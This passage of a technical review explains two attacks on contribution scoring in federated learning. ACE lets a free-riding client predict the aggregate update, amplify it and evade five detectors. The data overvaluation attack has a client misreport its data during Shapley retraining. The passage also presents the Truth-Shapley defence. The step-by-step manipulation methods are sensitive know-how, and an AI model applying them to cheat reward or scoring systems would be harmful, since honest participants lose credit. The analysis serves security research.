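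FedRecover also relies on regular corrections. By default, clients compute their real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five rounds. The server also asks for a real update whenever an estimate contains an abnormally large entry. The attacker in ACE cannot ask other clients for their updates, but it learns the true aggregate one round late, when the next global model arrives, so it starts each prediction from an aggregate that the server actually used.

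Xu and colleagues nevertheless warn that errors can accumulate over the rounds. For example, a bad prediction can enter the aggregate through the attacker's own update, shift the global model, and become part of the history the attacker uses to make its next prediction.

### Filtering out bad predictions

The attacker cannot measure the error of a prediction before sending it. Xu and colleagues use the size of the correction as a warning sign and accept the prediction only if

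$$\|H^t v\| \le \ell\,\|v\|, \qquad v = w^t - w^{t-1}$$

where $H^t v$ is the L-BFGS estimate, the double bars denote a vector's length and the attacker chooses $\ell$. They set it to 1, so the correction may not be larger than the last change in the model. In the first example with one parameter, the correction is 0.32 and the last change is 1.6, so the prediction passes easily.

With one parameter and $\ell = 1$, the filter rejects slopes steeper than 1 in either direction. An aggregate of $1.5w$, for example, would move the model from 10 to -5, then to 2.5, overshooting the optimum every time. When training is smooth, a slope that steep probably comes from a faulty estimate. L-BFGS can produce such an estimate because its formula divides by $y \cdot s$, which may be close to zero when the recorded changes are noisy. The filter does not check direction, though, so a correction of a reasonable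 size can pass even if it points the wrong way.

If the prediction fails, or if the attacker has not yet collected enough pairs in the opening rounds, it can train honestly for that round or use delta weights. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used delta weights with a little Gaussian noise in both cases, so their attacker never needed to train on its own data.

The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so small corrections trigger the fallback. The correct version, given here, is the one in the paper's text.

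### Predicting more than one round ahead

Honest clients usually make several passes over their data before sending an update. To imitate this, the attacker can repeat the prediction within a single round. It subtracts the predicted aggregate from the current model to predict the next model, adds the predicted changes to its stored pairs, and predicts again from there. It then sends the total change over all the steps. Xu and colleagues call this local evolution.

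In the example where $g = 0.2w$, the current model is 6.4 and the first predicted aggregate is 1.28, which gives a predicted model of 5.12. The second step is

$$1.28 + 0.2 \times (5.12 - 6.4) = 1.024$$

The attacker sends the sum, 2.304. If the server tests the attacker's model separately, as CFFL does, the model it tests is 4.096, one round ahead of the model the honest clients are about to produce.

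This also lets the attacker earn a positive leave-one-out score. Suppose nine honest clients each send 1.28 and the server weights everyone equally. The next model would be 5.12 without the attacker. Including the attacker raises the average update to 1.382, which brings the next model to 5.018, closer to the optimum at zero. Removing the attacker would increase the loss, so the attacker gets credit for pushing the model further in a direction the honest clients had already found.

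The second prediction starts from a predicted model instead of one the server has broadcast, so errors compound. If a later step fails the filter, the attacker stops and sends the total up to the last accepted step. Xu and colleagues used two steps against the three rules that use a validation set (FedSV, leave-one-out and CFFL). They used one step against GDR and RFFL because those rules depend only on the update's direction.

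### Computing and storage

One prediction takes roughly $m^3 + 6mp + p$ operations, where $m$ is the number of stored pairs and $p$ the number of parameters. With three pairs, this is about 19 operations per parameter. The number of operations in honest training also grows with the number of examples and the number of passes over them, neither of which affects prediction.

Xu and colleagues timed the attack and training with a small image network on an RTX 6000 Ada graphics processor. The attack took 0.004 seconds per round, while training took 1.10 seconds, about 270 times as long. Storing three pairs took 42.43 MB. Across three image datasets and all five scoring rules, training took 7.5 to 271 times as long as the attack. The attack adds no communication because the crafted update is the same size as an honest one.

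An attacker with several clients would compute the same prediction for each of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that each client add its own small amount of Gaussian noise, the same remedy Lin and colleagues used for delta weights.

### Amplifying the prediction

When the server scores by cosine similarity, the attacker can raise its score by multiplying its prediction by a number $c$ greater than 1. Scaling does not change the direction of the attacker's update, but the aggregate includes that update, and a longer update pulls the aggregate towards itself.

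Suppose the attacker sends the update (1, 0), one honest client sends (0, 1), and the server gives both the same weight. The average is (0.5, 0.5), and both clients have a cosine similarity of 0.707 to it. If the attacker sends (2, 0) instead, the average becomes (1, 0.5). The attacker's similarity rises to 0.894 and the honest client's falls to 0.447, even though the honest client's update has not changed.

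Under a rule that turns scores into aggregation weights, the higher score also gives the attacker more weight in the next round.

### What Xu and colleagues proved

Two propositions describe the effect of amplification. Let $\hat g_i$ be the attacker's update, $\lambda_i$ its weight and $g = \sum_j \lambda_j g_j$ the aggregate before amplification, which counts $\hat g_i$ as the attacker's term. After amplification, the aggregate is

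$$g' = g + (c-1)\,\lambda_i\,\hat g_i$$

Proposition 1 says that amplification never lowers the attacker's cosine similarity to the aggregate. For every $c \ge 1$,

$$\cos(g', c\hat g_i) \ge \cos(g, \hat g_i)$$

where cos is the similarity. (Xu and colleagues use cosine distance, one minus the similarity, so their inequality points the other way.)

For the proof, write $a = (c-1)\lambda_i$, which is zero or positive. Since stretching $\hat g_i$ does not change its direction, the change in similarity is

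$$\frac{\|g\|\,(g' \cdot \hat g_i) - \|g'\|\,(g \cdot \hat g_i)}{\|g'\|\,\|g\|\,\|\hat g_i\|}$$

Suppose first that $g \cdot \hat g_i$ is not negative. One side of a triangle cannot be longer than the other two together, so $\|g'\| \le \|g\| + a\|\hat g_i\|$. Substituting this and cancelling terms shows that the numerator is at least

$$a\,\|\hat g_i\|\,\big(\|g\|\,\|\hat g_i\| - g \cdot \hat g_i\big)$$

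This cannot be negative, because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The case in which $g \cdot \hat g_i$ is negative is similar. The extended version of the paper states a strict inequality, but the proof allows equality, which occurs, for instance, when the attacker has predicted the aggregate's direction perfectly and already has the maximum similarity of 1.

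A corollary adds that an attacker who already scores at least as high as another client will not fall behind it by amplifying.

Proposition 2 deals with an attacker who scores lower than some client $j$. It catches up with or overtakes that client if

$$c \ge 1 + \frac{\|\hat g_i\|\,(g \cdot g_j) - \|g_j\|\,(g \cdot \hat g_i)}{\lambda_i\,\|\hat g_i\|\,\big(\|g_j\|\,\|\hat g_i\| - \hat g_i \cdot g_j\big)}$$

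In an example with three equally weighted clients, the attacker sends (1, 0) and both honest clients send (0, 1). The attacker's similarity to the average is 0.447, and each honest client's is 0.894. The formula gives a threshold of $c = 2$, at which all three have a similarity of 0.707. At $c = 3$, the attacker's similarity rises to 0.832 and each honest client's falls to 0.555.

In this example, the attacker ranks first even though its update is at right angles to the majority's. The proofs don't rely on $\hat g_i$ being a prediction, so they apply equally to an arbitrary or harmful update. The attacker needs a good prediction to avoid damaging the model, because scaling up an update moves the model further in that update's direction, whether useful or harmful.

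Proposition 2 shows that a large enough $c$ exists, but the attacker can't calculate the threshold because the formula includes another client's update, which the attacker doesn't see. The attacker therefore has to guess. Xu and colleagues used $c = 1$ (no amplification) in their main experiments and tried values up to 2.5 separately.

Both proofs also require the server to combine the updates by a weighted sum, with weights that do not depend on the current round's updates, and to measure similarity to that same sum. RFFL as Xu and Lyu designed it does not do this, because the server first rescales each update to a standard length:

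$$g = \sum_j r_j\,\frac{\gamma\,g_j}{\|g_j\|}$$

Here $r_j$ is a client's reputation and $\gamma$ is a constant. If an attacker doubles its update, the rescaling shrinks it back to the same length, and the scores in the two-client example stay at 0.707. The version of RFFL that Xu and colleagues attacked omits this rescaling. In their version of GDR, the server scales updates to a common length before comparing them for the score, so amplifying an update doesn't change that round's score. Amplification still affects the model, because the server updates it with the sum of the original updates.

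Neither proposition applies to FedSV, leave-one-out or CFFL, whose scores depend on the loss or accuracy of models. Xu and colleagues also don't bound the error of the prediction itself. FedRecover has a bound for its repaired model, but the bound assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a limit on the L-BFGS error, and *FedRecover* notes that such assumptions may not hold for neural networks. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the predictions are close enough to raise a score in practice.

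## What the ACE experiments showed

Xu and colleagues tested ACE on simulated groups of clients, usually ten per group, and compared it with honest training and three simpler ways of raising a score. The attacker was normally the client that would have ranked last if it had trained honestly. ACE raised this client's score under all five scoring rules, often to first place, and in most tests the global model was more accurate than with honest training.

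### The set-up

The clients trained models to classify images from three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes). The models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were small networks with four trainable layers. The model for Tiny-ImageNet was VGG11, a 2014 design, pretrained on other photographs. All of these models are small by current standards, and none of the tests involved text.

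Xu and colleagues divided each dataset among the clients in three ways. With equal data, every client got the same number of images. With unequal sizes, the smallest client on CIFAR-10 held 731 images and the largest 7,265. With unequal classes, each client on CIFAR-10 had images from six to ten classes. The server kept 20% of the training images as its validation set. For CIFAR-10, that was 10,000 images from the same source as the clients' data, more than many real servers would have.

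Training ran for 60 rounds with only ten clients, which made exact Shapley values practical to compute. The server calculated scores but did not pay any rewards.

Xu and colleagues chose the lowest-scoring client as the attacker because a client that already ranks high has little room to climb. The results are therefore better evidence of how much a low-scoring client can gain than of how much an average one can.

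The three rival methods were:

- Delta weights, the free-rider attack from 2019, with a little Gaussian noise.
- Data augmentation, in which the client adds rotated, rescaled and cropped copies of its own images and then trains normally.
- A scaling attack, in which the client trains normally and doubles its update.

If $e_k^t$ is the score of client $k$ in round $t$, the client's share of all scores is

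$$\mathrm{CS}_k = \frac{\sum_t e_k^t}{\sum_j \sum_t e_j^t}$$

The average share among ten clients is 0.1. The second measure, rank gain, is the number of places the attacker climbs compared with honest training, so a gain of 9 takes it from last to first.

### Shares and ranks

The table shows the attacker's share on CIFAR-10 with honest training and with ACE, with the rank gain in brackets. The leave-one-out figures for unequal classes come from a run in which the server selected 70% of the clients each round, because the published figures for full selection repeat those for FedSV.

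| Scoring rule | Equal data | Unequal sizes | Unequal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSV | 0.092 → 0.151 (9) | -0.024 → 0.137 (8) | -0.392 → 0.119 (5) |
| Leave-one-out | 0.051 → 0.231 (9) | -0.136 → 0.174 (8) | -1.993 → -0.060 (5) |
| CFFL | 0.099 → 0.105 (9) | 0.086 → 0.106 (8) | 0.079 → 0.115 (8) |
| RFFL | 0.096 → 0.192 (9) | 0.045 → 0.196 (9) | 0.096 → 0.189 (9) |

Under CFFL with equal data, the attacker's share increases only slightly, but this moves the attacker from last place to first because ten models of similar accuracy all get a share of about 0.1. A payment proportional to shares would rise by only 6%, but a bonus for the top client would go to the attacker.

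RFFL lets an attacker score much further above honest clients. With equal data, the attacker's share was 0.192, while the other nine clients averaged 0.090. Since a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, the honest updates' average similarity to the aggregate must have been at most 0.47. Even clients with equally good data send updates that point in quite different directions, so an update close to their average easily scores higher than each of theirs.

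Under FedSV and leave-one-out, a client whose updates increase the validation loss gets a negative score. With unequal classes, most of the attacker's gain under these two rules came from no longer doing damage. It rose only from tenth to fifth, and its leave-one-out share was still slightly negative. The leave-one-out share can start as low as -1.993 because each score is divided by the total, which is small when positive and negative scores partly cancel.

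ACE also did well against the rival methods when data were non-IID. On Tiny-ImageNet with unequal classes, it gave the attacker a CFFL share of 0.108 and second place, while all three rival methods left the attacker in last place. Under RFFL with unequal classes, some rival methods raised the attacker as many places as ACE did, but ACE gave it the highest share.

When clients had equal data, augmentation scored slightly better than ACE in a few cases. Xu and colleagues explain that the extra images give the augmenting client an advantage over others whose data would otherwise be just as good. Augmentation is hardly an attack, since the client does more work and the model may benefit. On CIFAR-10 under CFFL, one client's augmentation raised the final accuracy from 71.84% to 73.08%.

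The ACE experiments covered FedSV, leave-one-out and CFFL as well as a scoring scheme based on cosine distance. Pejo and colleagues later described ACE as an attack on a rudimentary cosine-distance scheme and said that its creators had studied only this case, but that is true only of the two propositions about amplification. A fairer criticism is that ACE does not optimise its update against any of these scores.

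### Varying the attack and the group

The attacker's advantage grew with the number of clients. Under RFFL with equal data, its share was 1.9 times the average among 10 clients, 2.5 times among 20 and 3.0 times among 50. One likely reason is that each client in a larger group has fewer images and makes up less of the aggregate, so its honest update resembles the aggregate less. Xu and colleagues tested CFFL and RFFL with all three data splits and all three group sizes. The attacker came first in 14 of the 18 combinations, and its worst result was fourth out of 20.

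In other experiments, the attacker controlled 10% to 30% of the clients under RFFL. The attacker's clients always had a higher combined share than they did with honest training.

The attack was somewhat weaker when the server selected only half the clients in each round instead of all of them. Under FedSV, the attacker gained eight places instead of nine with equal data, and six instead of eight with unequal sizes. With unequal classes, the attacker gained five places either way. Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to less accurate predictions.

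In another test, the attacker guessed which scoring rule the server used. It climbed eight or nine places in all 25 combinations of guessed and actual rules. However, the guess only determines whether the attacker predicts one step ahead or two, so the combinations test only two versions of ACE against five rules.

The other variations concern the attacker's settings:

- **History.** Storing two, three, four or five pairs of past changes made little difference to the rank gain.
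- **Number of steps.** Two steps worked best under FedSV. Under leave-one-out, more steps generally helped when clients had equal data. Under CFFL, extra steps lowered the score in all three splits, so the two-step attack in the main experiments was not the strongest one available.
- **Amplification.** Multiplying the update by 2.5 under RFFL raised the attacker's share from 0.192 to 0.207 with equal data, from 0.196 to 0.212 with unequal sizes and from 0.189 to 0.205 with unequal classes. These are small gains because a good prediction already scores close to the maximum.

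The filter for bad predictions mattered in only one of the six cases tested. Under CFFL with unequal sizes, removing it cut the attacker's share from 0.106 to 0.053 and left the attacker in last place. The global model's accuracy also fell to 56.87%, compared with 62.03% with the filter and 60.65% with honest training. Under RFFL, the results with and without the filter were identical to four decimal places, so the filter probably never rejected a prediction there.

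### The accuracy of the global model

Xu and colleagues say that, in the worst case, ACE keeps the final model's accuracy within 1% of the best. But in three of the 45 combinations of scoring rule, image dataset and data split they report, the gap is more than 1%. All three use CIFAR-10 with an equal data split, and in each, data augmentation gave the best accuracy.

| Scoring rule | Honest training | Data augmentation | ACE | ACE below best |
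|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFFL | 71.84% | 73.08% | 70.44% | 2.64 points |
| GDR | 70.97% | 72.01% | 70.27% | 1.74 points |
| RFFL | 71.78% | 71.84% | 70.72% | 1.12 points |

Honest training is the fairer comparison, because a server would not normally expect its weakest client to augment its data. Compared with honest training, ACE caused a drop of 1.40 points under CFFL, 1.06 under RFFL and 0.70 under GDR. In the other 42 combinations, any drop was less than one point. Xu and colleagues give no error ranges, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

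The loss occurs because, when all clients have equally good data, an attacker that stops training deprives the model of a tenth of its training images.

An attacker that wants a better model can train honestly, instead of sending delta weights, whenever it has no usable prediction. Under CFFL with equal data, this brought accuracy back to 71.77%, almost the same as with honest training throughout, and the attacker still came first. (The text of *ACE* and the caption of the relevant table disagree on which fallback strategy is which, but the numbers fit the caption.) With unequal classes, the honest fallback reduced the attacker's share from 0.115 to 0.095, and the attacker climbed three places instead of eight.

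ACE produced a more accurate model than honest training in 27 of the 45 combinations. With unequal classes, it raised accuracy in 12 of 15, by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points. The exceptions were the three RFFL runs, where accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The largest gain was on MNIST under CFFL, from 79.43% to 83.18%.

A client with poor data can help the model by withholding its own update. If a client has images of only six of the ten digits, training makes its local model less likely to predict the other four, and averaging passes some of this bias on to the global model. An ACE attacker instead sends a prediction of the aggregate, which draws on clients that have all ten digits.

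The results for delta weights support this explanation. On the same MNIST task, repeating the previous aggregate raised accuracy to 82.26%, a gain about three quarters as large as ACE's. Most of ACE's benefit came from leaving out the poor update, and the rest came from better prediction.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ACE reduced accuracy by at most 1.40 percentage points compared with honest training. This contradicts *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025), which states that ACE reduces accuracy by 20–40%.

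### Five detectors

Xu and colleagues then tested whether existing defences would detect the attackers. They adapted five defences so that the server flagged suspects in every round, and gave the server the number of attackers.

The small example from the previous section shows how each detector works. Honest clients A and B send (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker D sends their average, (0.5, 0.5).

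| Detector | Whom it flags | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | The client with the largest total distance to the others | A and B total 2.12, D 1.41 |
| Trimmed-Mean | The client whose entries are most often the largest or smallest | A and B are extreme in both entries, D in neither |
| FABA | The client furthest from the average | A and B are 0.71 away, D is 0 away |
| Sniper | Everyone outside the largest group of mutually close updates | With a cut-off of 1, either A or B but never D |
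| FoolsGold | Clients whose past updates point in similar directions | D has a similarity of 0.71 to A and B, which have 0 to each other |

The first four look for updates that differ from the rest. Multi-Krum is based on Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for distributed training in which some machines may send arbitrary vectors. In Krum, a server that expects $f$ bad clients among $n$ scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a slightly modified version.

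The version in the ACE tests adds up distances to all the other clients instead of just the nearest ones. This favours an attacker that sends the average. For any update $u$, if $\bar g$ is the average of all $n$ updates $g_j$,

$$\sum_j \|u-g_j\|^2 = n\,\|u-\bar g\|^2 + \sum_j \|g_j-\bar g\|^2$$

The last sum is the same for every client, so ranking clients by total squared distance gives the same order as ranking them by distance from the average. An update equal to the average gets the lowest possible total. The tests used plain distances instead of squared ones, so these results hold only approximately there.

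Blanchard and colleagues had warned about this weakness in 2017, when they showed that colluding attackers could defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Some attackers send extreme updates to shift the average, and another sends an update equal to the shifted average. For this reason, Krum counts only an update's distances to its nearest neighbours. ACE does not need attackers to shift the average, because it imitates the average of the honest updates.

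FoolsGold instead looks for updates that are too similar. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) to counter an attacker with many accounts, called Sybils, that all push the model towards the same false answer. Honest clients have different data, so their updates should vary more than those of the Sybils. The server compares each client's accumulated updates with everyone else's and reduces the influence of clients whose updates look alike.

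Xu and colleagues ran all five detectors on CIFAR-10 under CFFL and RFFL with the three data splits, making 30 combinations. They measured recall, the fraction of the attacker's updates that the server flagged. Recall was 0.017 in 17 combinations, zero in 11 and 0.033 in two. A server that flagged one client at random each round would have a recall of 0.100.

The attacker sent one update in each of the 60 rounds, so a recall of 0.017 (1/60) means that the server flagged the attacker once, and a recall of 0.033 means that it did so twice. Random guessing would flag the attacker six times on average. The single detection was probably in the first round, when the attacker had no earlier model to subtract and so nothing to imitate. FoolsGold never flagged the attacker.

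This result for FoolsGold is surprising because D belongs to both of the most similar pairs in the example, so a search for excessive similarity should flag it. Xu and colleagues say that ACE updates are neither unusually similar to the honest ones nor unusually different from them. The result may also have depended on how the server chose its suspect. With a single attacker, every suspicious pair contains an honest client, and Xu and colleagues do not explain which member the server flagged. The test also provides little evidence about the situation FoolsGold was built for, in which several ACE clients would send nearly the same prediction.

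Amplification did not make the attack much easier to detect. Under RFFL with equal data, even when the attacker multiplied its update by 2.5, no detector caught it more than once. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose all honest updates have length 1 and a similarity of 0.47 to their average. The average then has length 0.47, and each honest update is 0.88 away from it. An attacker that sends 2.5 times the average is 0.71 away. It would have to multiply its update by almost 2.9 to be farther from the average than the honest updates are.

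### Could a server use the low detection rate?

If a detector flags the attacker less often than chance, it might seem useful for the server to suspect the client that it almost never flags. If the server were equally likely to flag any of the ten clients, independently in each round, the probability of it flagging a given client at most once in 60 rounds would be only 1.4%. The attacker's low number of flags is therefore unlikely to be pure luck.

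But the rounds are not independent. An honest client with unusual data may be the furthest from the rest in almost every round. If the server flagged this client 59 times, it would rarely have flagged the attacker or any of the other eight honest clients. Xu and colleagues report only how often the server flagged the attacker, so readers cannot tell how unusual that count was.

The distances are more informative than the flags. A server could look for the client whose updates are unusually close to the average. This might work well when clients have equal data, because the attacker's similarity under RFFL was about twice that of the honest clients.

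With non-IID data, some honest clients are close to the average too. A client with a large and varied dataset tends to send a typical update, and FedAvg also gives that update a large weight in the average. In one experiment by Pejo and colleagues, the client with 51.1% of the data received 55.6% of the total ADP score, which rewards similarity to the aggregate. A detector that looked for central clients would flag this one first. Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure-CHG* that clients with rare data already do badly under rules that reward similarity. The reversed detector would penalize the most typical clients as well.

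The signal may also fade during training. Che and colleagues argue that all updates shrink as the model converges, which makes honest and malicious ones harder to tell apart by distance. They tested Multi-Krum with 20% of clients deliberately mislabelling images. The defence broke down after about 20 rounds, and the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average over the next 30. That attack differs from ACE, but a detector based on closeness to the average would rely on the same shrinking distances.

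An attacker that knew about the reversed detector could also add random noise to its prediction. In a model with many parameters, noise equal in length to the prediction would reduce a similarity of 1 to about 0.71, and noise 1.9 times as long would reduce it to 0.47, the upper limit for the average honest client in the equal-data test. The attacker would then look like the other clients and earn a roughly average share. A client with average data would therefore have little reason to cheat, but the client with only 731 images, whose honest share was 0.045, could still roughly double its score.

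## Misreporting data while Shapley values are computed, 2025

ACE exploits servers that compute scores from the updates clients sent during training. A server can instead follow the original definition of the Shapley value and have every coalition train its own model after the main training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* that clients can cheat this method too, using what they call the data overvaluation attack. A client helps train many of the coalition models, and it can use better data than it should for some and worse data for others, depending on how each model's quality affects the client's score.

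The client trains honestly until the global model is finished and misreports its data only in the scoring phase, so the attack involves no poisoned training update. During scoring, the server measures the quality of the finished model and retrains only the smaller coalitions, so nothing the client does then can change the global model. The server can't check which data the client used because the data never leave the client.

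The attack applies to servers that score parts of a client's data separately. Zheng and colleagues assume each client's data come in blocks with different distributions, such as rental listings from different groups of states. The server adds the scores of a client's blocks to get the client's score. Block scores also help the server choose data for the next model and divide rewards. A coalition is any set of blocks, so it may include only some of a client's data, and the client is supposed to train only on those blocks.

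### How the client knows which way to cheat

The attack works against any linear score, meaning one for which the scores under two quality measures add up to the score under their sum. The Shapley value and the leave-one-out score are both linear. Every such score is a weighted sum of coalition qualities:

$$\phi_i = \sum_S \beta_i(S)\,v(S)$$

To see why, let $\delta_S$ be the quality measure that gives 1 to coalition $S$ and 0 to every other coalition. Any quality measure $v$ is then the sum of $v(S)\,\delta_S$ over all coalitions $S$. By linearity, client $i$'s score under $v$ is the sum of $v(S)\,\beta_i(S)$, where the weight $\beta_i(S)$ is client $i$'s score under $\delta_S$.

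The weights depend on the scoring rule and on who owns which blocks, but not on what the blocks contain, so a client can calculate them before scoring begins. The client gains by improving the models of coalitions with positive weights and worsening the models of those with negative weights.

For the Shapley value, suppose there are $m$ blocks in total, of which client $i$ owns $m_i$, and coalition $S$ has $s$ blocks, of which client $i$ owns $s_i$. For every coalition except the empty one and the full set, the weight is

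$$\beta_i(S) = (m\,s_i - m_i\,s)\,\frac{(s-1)!\,(m-s-1)!}{m!}$$

The full set has weight $m_i/m$. The first factor determines the sign, which is positive when the client owns a larger share of the coalition's blocks than of all blocks.

Suppose client 1 has blocks a and b and client 2 has block c. The table gives client 1's weights, with invented qualities for honest and dishonest scoring.

| Coalition | Client 1's weight | What client 1 can do | Honest quality | Quality under attack |
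|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1/6 | Raise it | 50 | 70 |
| {b} | 1/6 | Raise it | 50 | 70 |
| {a, b} | 1/3 | Nothing useful, since it already uses all its data | 70 | 70 |
| {a, c} | -1/6 | Lower it | 80 | 40 |
| {b, c} | -1/6 | Lower it | 80 | 40 |
| {c} | -1/3 | Nothing, since it takes no part | 60 | 60 |
| {a, b, c} | 2/3 | Nothing, since this is the finished global model | 90 | 90 |

The weight on {a, c} is negative because of the order a, c, b. In that order, client 1 gets credit for whatever b adds to {a, c}, so a bad model for {a, c} makes b look more valuable. In the order c, a, b, the quality of {a, c} cancels out, because b gains any credit that a loses, and client 1 owns both.

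With honest scoring, client 1's Shapley value is

$$\frac{50+50}{6} + \frac{70}{3} - \frac{80+80}{6} - \frac{60}{3} + \frac{2 \times 90}{3} = 53.3$$

In the attack, client 1 trains on both blocks when the server asks it to train alone on one, which raises {a} and {b} to 70. When it is asked to train on one block with client 2, it spoils its data, which lowers {a, c} and {b, c} to 40. Its score rises by 20 points to 73.3, with 6.7 points coming from improving models and 13.3 from spoiling them. Because Shapley values add up to the quality of the full model, client 2's score falls by the same 20 points, from 36.7 to 16.7.

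Other linear scores, such as Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value, need not have a fixed total. Beta Shapley changes how much coalitions of each size count, while the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight when averaging a block's contributions. Under these scores, a change that helps the attacker might also help its competitors. The attack therefore changes a coalition's quality only if doing so raises the attacker's score without raising the others' combined score.

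### Better and worse data

To improve a coalition model, the attacker trains on its whole dataset when the server has asked for only part of it. To damage one, it flips the features of its examples. Zheng and colleagues tried this with three kinds of federated learning, in which clients send the server different things:

- In FedAvg, clients send trained models, and the server can't easily tell which blocks produced them.
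- In SplitFed, the network is divided between the clients and the server, and clients send an internal representation of each example. Using extra blocks would produce too many of these. The attacker instead shuffles its whole dataset and deals it into new blocks of the original sizes, each of which resembles the whole dataset.
- In FedMD, clients send their models' predictions on a shared public dataset. The number of predictions is the same whatever data the client trained on.

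Attackers have fewer options in vertical federated learning, where the blocks contain different features, such as income in one and payment history in another. They can still spoil their data, but they have no obvious way to add the features a coalition lacks, because its model accepts only the features in its own blocks.

### What the attack achieved

The experiments covered seven tasks: three on images, two on text, and one each on bank marketing and apartment rents. Each task had 8,000 training and 2,000 validation examples. Zheng and colleagues divided the training examples into nine to eleven non-IID blocks and distributed them among three clients. They ran every experiment 15 times with a randomly chosen attacker. With nine blocks, the server needs 510 coalition models besides the global one, and with eleven it needs 2,046. The networks were small, and each model trained for only three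 rounds.

The table shows the average change in scores over the seven tasks and three kinds of federated learning.

| Scoring rule | Attacker's score | Other clients' total score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +77% | -90% |
| Leave-one-out | +97% | 0% |
| Beta Shapley | +85% | -35% |
| Banzhaf value | +51% | -71% |

These are symmetric percentages, which divide the change by the average of the old and new values instead of by the old value, and they cannot exceed 200%. A positive score that rises by 77% on this measure becomes about 2.3 times as large, and one that rises by 97% becomes about 2.9 times as large. The largest rise in the Shapley value, on images of clothing with SplitFed, was 120%, or a factor of four.

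The attack did not change the other clients' leave-one-out scores. Those scores depend on coalitions that lack one of the other clients' blocks but include all of the attacker's. Such coalitions have no weight in the attacker's own score, so the attacker trained honestly for them.

The largest rise in the leave-one-out score was 187%, on apartment rents with FedMD.

Leave-one-out percentages can be this large because the honest score is often close to zero. In the example with blocks a, b and c, client 1's honest leave-one-out score is

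$$(90 - 80) + (90 - 80) = 20$$

The attack lowers both 80s to 40 and raises the score fivefold, to 100. Now suppose a and b are so similar that removing either one lowers the quality only to 89.9. The honest score is then 0.2, and the same attack raises it 500-fold, to 100. The attacker gains only moderately more, 99.8 points instead of 80, but the symmetric rise goes from 133% to 199%, almost the maximum. With nine or more blocks, removing just one will often barely change the quality.

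The attack does not change the current global model, but it can harm the next one if the server uses the scores to select data. Zheng and colleagues compared models trained on blocks selected using honest scores with models trained on blocks selected using inflated scores. When the server kept all blocks with above-average Shapley values, the attack lowered the new model's quality by 8.3% on average. The largest drop was 41.4%, on a text task with leave-one-out scores.

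The results also depend on how the server measures quality. The attacker's Shapley value rose by an average of 103% when the server used the improvement in validation loss, compared with 77% when it used accuracy.

### Hiding the coalition from the client

The attacker needs to know which coalition the server is measuring. A server could keep this secret, but it still has to tell each client which of its own blocks to use. Zheng and colleagues point out that the client can then calculate the average weight of the coalitions it might be in and act on the sign of that average.

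In the example, if the server asks client 1 for block a alone, the coalition is either {a}, with weight 1/6, or {a, c}, with weight -1/6. If the two are equally likely, the average weight is zero, and client 1 cannot tell whether the weight is positive or negative. But client 1 can gain by always training on both blocks. This raises {a} from 50 to 70 and {a, c} from 80 to 90. The extra data help more when client 2 is absent, which is when the weight is positive, so client 1's score rises from 53.3 to 56.7.

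Secrecy gave limited protection in the experiments. It reduced the average rise in the attacker's Shapley value from 77% to 52%. The rise in the leave-one-out score stayed at 97%, because a client that is asked for all but one of its blocks knows that the weight is negative or zero and can safely spoil its data. The attacker's Banzhaf value rose by 74% with secrecy, up from 51% without it, although the other clients' total now rose too.

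Another option is to rebuild coalition models from gradients instead of retraining them. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists this among the ways to speed up Shapley calculations, and FedSV does it with updates. Each client then sends one update per round, which is used for every coalition it belongs to, so it can't send different updates for different coalitions. However, the server has to see each client's update separately, and a client can craft that update in advance, as in ACE. Computing block scores would also require a separate update for each block.

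### When a linear score is truthful

Zheng and colleagues also worked out which linear scores give clients no reason to misreport. They borrowed their definition of truthfulness from auction theory, where an auction is Bayesian incentive compatible if honest bidding is each bidder's best strategy given its beliefs about the others. Here, the data a client uses in retraining take the place of the bid. A score is truthful if client $i$ maximizes its own expected score and minimizes the other clients' expected total by using its data honestly.

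Their theorem assumes that each client believes its full dataset is the best training data it has. They argue that a client that knew of better data would already have used it in the main training, because a better global model earns the client more.

Under this assumption, a linear score is truthful exactly when its weights satisfy two conditions for every coalition that client $i$ helps to retrain:

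- If the coalition includes all of client $i$'s blocks, then $\beta_i(S) \ge 0$, and the other clients' combined weight is zero or negative.
- If it includes only some of them, both weights are zero.

A client asked to use only part of its data can improve the model by adding the rest or worsen it by spoiling the part it uses, so any nonzero weight rewards one of these manipulations. A client asked to use all its data has none left to add. It can still spoil its data, but with a positive weight this lowers its own score.

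The published theorem also requires zero weight for coalitions that contain none of the client's data. This can't be intended, because it would rule out the truthful score that Zheng and colleagues later propose. The client can't influence those coalitions, so their weights don't matter for truthfulness.

The Shapley value over blocks fails the test. In the example, {a}, {b}, {a, c} and {b, c} each include only part of client 1's data, and all four have nonzero weights.

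### Truth-Shapley

Truth-Shapley avoids partial datasets by calculating scores in two stages. The first treats each client as a single player with all its data and computes an ordinary Shapley value. In the example, client 1 joins first in one order and second in the other, so its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v(ab) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(v(abc) - v(c)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 70 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times(90-60) = 50$$

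Client 2 gets the remaining 40. The formula uses none of the four coalitions that client 1 manipulated. Client 1 could still spoil its data for {a, b}, but it would lose half a point for every point by which quality fell.

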